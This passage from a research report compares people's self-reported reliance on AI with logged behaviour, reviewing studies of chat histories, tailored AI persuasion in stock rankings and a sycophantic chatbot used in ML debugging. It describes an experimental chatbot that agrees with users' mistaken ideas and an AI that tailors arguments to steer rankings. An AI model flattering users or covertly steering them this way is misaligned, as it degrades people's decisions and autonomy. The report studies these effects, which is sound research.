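In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people how they used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, then had them upload their chat histories, which came to 140,834 messages. The researchers distinguished eight uses. In four, the person asks the AI for an answer, such as a decision or an interpretation of someone's behaviour. In the other four, the person asks for help in reaching an answer, such as a list of options or a range of views.

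Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their own most frequent use, compared with the six or seven expected if they had picked at random from the eight uses. They tended to underestimate how often they asked the AI to decide, which was the most common use in the histories but came third in their own rankings. They tended to overestimate how often they asked it to lay out different perspectives, which came second in their rankings but second to last in the histories.

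The comparison covers the same people, but it relies on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to interpret their histories. The model labelled each message, and it agreed with two human coders on 72 and 74 percent of a test sample. Some of the participants' apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling errors. The labels also depend on how people phrase their messages. Someone who types "should I quit my job?" may want a verdict, or may just find the question the quickest way to start thinking. The model would probably label the message as asking for a decision in either case, but the person remembers what she wanted.

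After seeing an analysis of their histories, 92 percent of participants agreed that it was accurate, and two-thirds expressed surprise. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than the figure suggests, because people readily accept a plausible account of their behaviour when a researcher offers one. However, Cheng and colleagues did show each person examples from their own messages, which they could check the analysis against.

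Neither this study nor the one on simple tasks measured reliance as this report defines it. Yu and colleagues counted how often people prompted a chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues counted what people asked for. These counts don't show whether people acted on the replies, since a person can ask an AI whether to leave her husband and then ignore the answer.

### Feeling influenced

Researchers can also ask people directly whether an AI influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people with some experience of investing ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The companies' names were hidden and there was no correct order. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. It used the same evidence about the companies with all participants, but for a randomly chosen half it tied its arguments to their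 age, job, income and values.

Tailored arguments led more people to change their ranking (59 percent, compared with 35 percent without tailoring) and moved people further towards the AI's order. Their opinions of the AI hardly differed, so measuring only trust would have missed the effect. They rated its competence and reliability at 5.41 out of 7 with tailoring and 5.25 without, and their ratings of how good its responses were and how right its ranking seemed did not differ significantly.

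However, people reported being more influenced, with an average rating of 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.46. This is some evidence that people can tell when an AI has swayed them. But they rated its influence after giving their second ranking, so anyone who had changed their ranking could have inferred from the change that the AI was responsible.

Self-described beginners and intermediate investors also felt more influenced than advanced ones (5.14 against 4.29). More of them changed their rankings (52 percent against 39), though this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Advanced investors changed their rankings less often even though they rated the AI higher on honesty and ethics.

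How much people felt the AI had influenced them didn't always match what they did. Those whose initial rankings differed most from the AI's were more likely to change them, but they reported hardly any more influence than others and thought the AI's ranking was less right. The rankings were also only stated choices, since nobody invested any money. When people rated how likely they were to buy each stock, tailoring made no detectable difference, so two measures of the same person's decision can also disagree.

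### Failing to notice flattery

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students who were fairly new to machine learning tried to repair two faulty models. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each and used a different chatbot each time. One chatbot was sycophantic, agreeing with students' mistaken ideas, while the other corrected them. Students achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement in a model's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5 percent with the sycophantic one.

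Students gave both chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability. In interviews, 12 noticed no difference between the two and five mentioned something unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting. Only seven described a difference in how readily the chatbots agreed with them.

The researchers also coded how students had relied on each chatbot. Students spent 47 percent of their time overrelying on the sycophantic chatbot and 3 percent on the corrective one. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because the researchers counted overreliance only when a chatbot had confirmed a mistaken idea, and the corrective one seldom did. The difference in the repaired models is better evidence of harm because it doesn't depend on the coding.

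By the same coding, students relied on the two chatbots about equally often overall, so their similar answers to "I can rely on the chatbot" fit the amount of reliance quite well. But they didn't recognise that half of this reliance was leading them astray. They did say that the corrective chatbot had given them more alternative ideas and that their model had improved more with it. Some noticed that a session had gone badly but blamed themselves, including one who thought they had asked the sycophantic chatbot the wrong questions.

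Professionals can also report a change in their reliance that didn't happen. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a study for the US intelligence community, tested how much explanation people should receive with an AI's recommendations. Participants who received more explanation said they relied more on the AI's advice, but their decisions did not show this increase. Perhaps they valued the explanations and assumed they must have used them.

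### Five explanations

These results have at least five possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same study. For each explanation, the table gives a possible result from the triage task that would point to it.

| Explanation | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Trust and reliance are different things | Nurses' trust ratings don't match the log, but their answers to "on which letters did you change your mind because of the AI?" do |
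| One general rating stands against many single choices | The match improves when researchers average more decisions or ask about each letter, and group averages agreed from the start |
| Influence goes unnoticed | A more persuasive display, given to nurses at random, changes more of their decisions but not how much influence they report |
| People present themselves well | Nurses admit to more reliance if they hear, before answering, that someone will check the log |
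| The log measures agreement | The gap closes once researchers subtract how often nurses reach the AI's answer without seeing it |

The difference between trust and reliance is best supported as an explanation where researchers asked people for their opinions of the AI. Tailored arguments changed people's rankings without changing their trust, and the advanced investors trusted the AI more on ethical grounds but followed it less. People can also have a low opinion of an adviser and still follow it on a question they can't answer. But this explanation doesn't cover people who misremember what they asked a chatbot, or Hood's participants, who described their reliance, not their trust.

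A general rating would match single decisions poorly even if it were perfect. Suppose a nurse could state exactly how often she follows the AI when they disagree. If the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between nurses is ρ, the correlation between her statement and her behaviour, averaged over m disagreements, would be

r = √[mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

If ρ is 0.2, as assumed earlier for the nurses, the correlation would be only 0.45 for one decision, 0.82 for eight and 0.94 for thirty. A study that compares a rating with a single final choice can therefore find a weak link between them even when people know themselves perfectly.

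This kind of noise weakens correlations but doesn't shift averages in one direction. It could explain why individuals' ratings fail to predict their choices, but not why one group used AI for 47 percent of tasks when another predicted 33 percent, or why people's memories were biased towards asking for perspectives and away from asking for decisions.

It is hard to show that an AI influenced people without their noticing. The students who worked with the sycophantic chatbot come closest, but they failed to notice how it behaved and may still have noticed that they followed it. In the stock experiment, reported influence rose along with actual influence, the opposite of what we would expect if people hadn't noticed it. To find out whether people had felt the influence or inferred it, researchers could repeat Morris and colleagues' comparison with outside observers, showing the observers each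 participant's two rankings and the AI's. The physicians who denied that AI had influenced them may be a better example, though that evidence also comes from comparing groups.

People probably adjust their accounts to some extent to look better. Asking an AI to add 27 and 56 is a little embarrassing, and the gap between predictions and use was widest for easy tasks. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study felt "a little gross" on learning how often they had asked the AI what to do. But honest memory could produce the same bias, since people may remember a long discussion of a problem better than ten quick requests for a verdict. Hood's professionals don't fit the image explanation well, because we would expect experts protecting their image to understate their reliance on AI.

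Telling people that someone will check the log is an imperfect test of whether embarrassment distorts their answers, because they may also try harder to remember. Researchers could add questions with no embarrassing answer, such as how many letters mentioned chest pain. If the warning makes those answers more accurate too, effort is part of the reason the answers about reliance improved.

The choice of what to log explains more of the gap between stated and logged reliance than the headline figures suggest. About two-thirds of the 61 percent who followed the discredited adviser might have switched anyway. "Used AI" can mean opening a chatbot to check a sum, and "asked for a decision" can describe how someone phrased a question. In most of these studies, the log and the question measured slightly different things, so a researcher should check that they match before concluding that people don't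 know how much they rely on AI.

### How much of this applies to thinking aloud

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ratings, surveys and choices on a screen. None of these studies had people think aloud while deciding whether to follow an AI. The students in the sycophancy study did think aloud, but only while answering the quiz and survey that followed each task. So we don't know how large the gap between stated and logged reliance would be if people spoke while deciding, and researchers have to work out which of its causes would still apply.

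Thinking aloud should mostly remove errors caused by mistaken predictions and faulty memories of long-term use. When the nurse says "Urgent, it says" with the letter in front of her, she doesn't have to predict anything or recall months of conversations. She is also talking about one letter, so researchers needn't compare a general opinion with a particular choice. Some of her remarks will still be general, such as "it's usually right". If researchers code these remarks as reliance, they will reintroduce the gap between trust and behaviour in the transcript.

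People may try harder to look good when thinking aloud. The people who rated stocks or uploaded their histories did so online, whereas a nurse thinking aloud may have a researcher beside her, and she can easily leave out "I'll just go with it". But she has less time to compose a flattering account than she would in an interview, and she may not realise until later which of her remarks look bad.

When researchers log agreement with the AI as reliance, participants' think-aloud comments can help them interpret the log, though the comments don't correct it. For example, a nurse who says "this has to be urgent" before the AI's advice appears probably didn't get her answer from the AI, even if the two agree.

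Think-aloud studies would miss almost all influence that people don't notice. If a chatbot has just confirmed someone's mistaken idea, she might say "right, that's what I thought", which would faithfully report her thoughts. She couldn't add that a different chatbot would have corrected her, because she hasn't seen its reply. Only a researcher who knows the right answer, or who has compared the two chatbots, could recognise the remark as a sign of overreliance.

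Think-aloud studies may more easily detect when people follow an AI because they have run out of ideas. One student spent several rounds trying to make the sycophantic chatbot's irrelevant code work, and said afterwards, "I was lost... when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". This matched what the researchers saw in the session. If the student had been thinking aloud, they would probably have voiced some of that confusion as it happened, and revealed the moment they gave up on their own ideas. If the student rated the two chatbots similarly, those ratings would have shown none of this.

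Researchers could measure how much the gap shrinks by collecting both kinds of statement from the same nurses. Each nurse would think aloud through the letters, then rate how much she had relied on the AI overall. Coders who didn't know her final answers would judge from her speech whether she seemed to be using the advice on each letter. If their codes predict her switches better than her rating does, thinking aloud captured information about her reliance that the rating missed. Because the rating is an overall one, the researchers should compare it with her average rate of switching across all the letters on which she and the AI disagreed.

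Some of the data for a smaller test may already exist. Jones and colleagues asked people to write a reason each time they updated an answer, and they have published their data. People may use a written reason to justify their decision, but each reason is tied to one decision and written within moments of it. If the published files include the reasons, someone could check how many of the students who followed the discredited adviser mentioned it, and whether those who mentioned it also gave it the lowest ratings.
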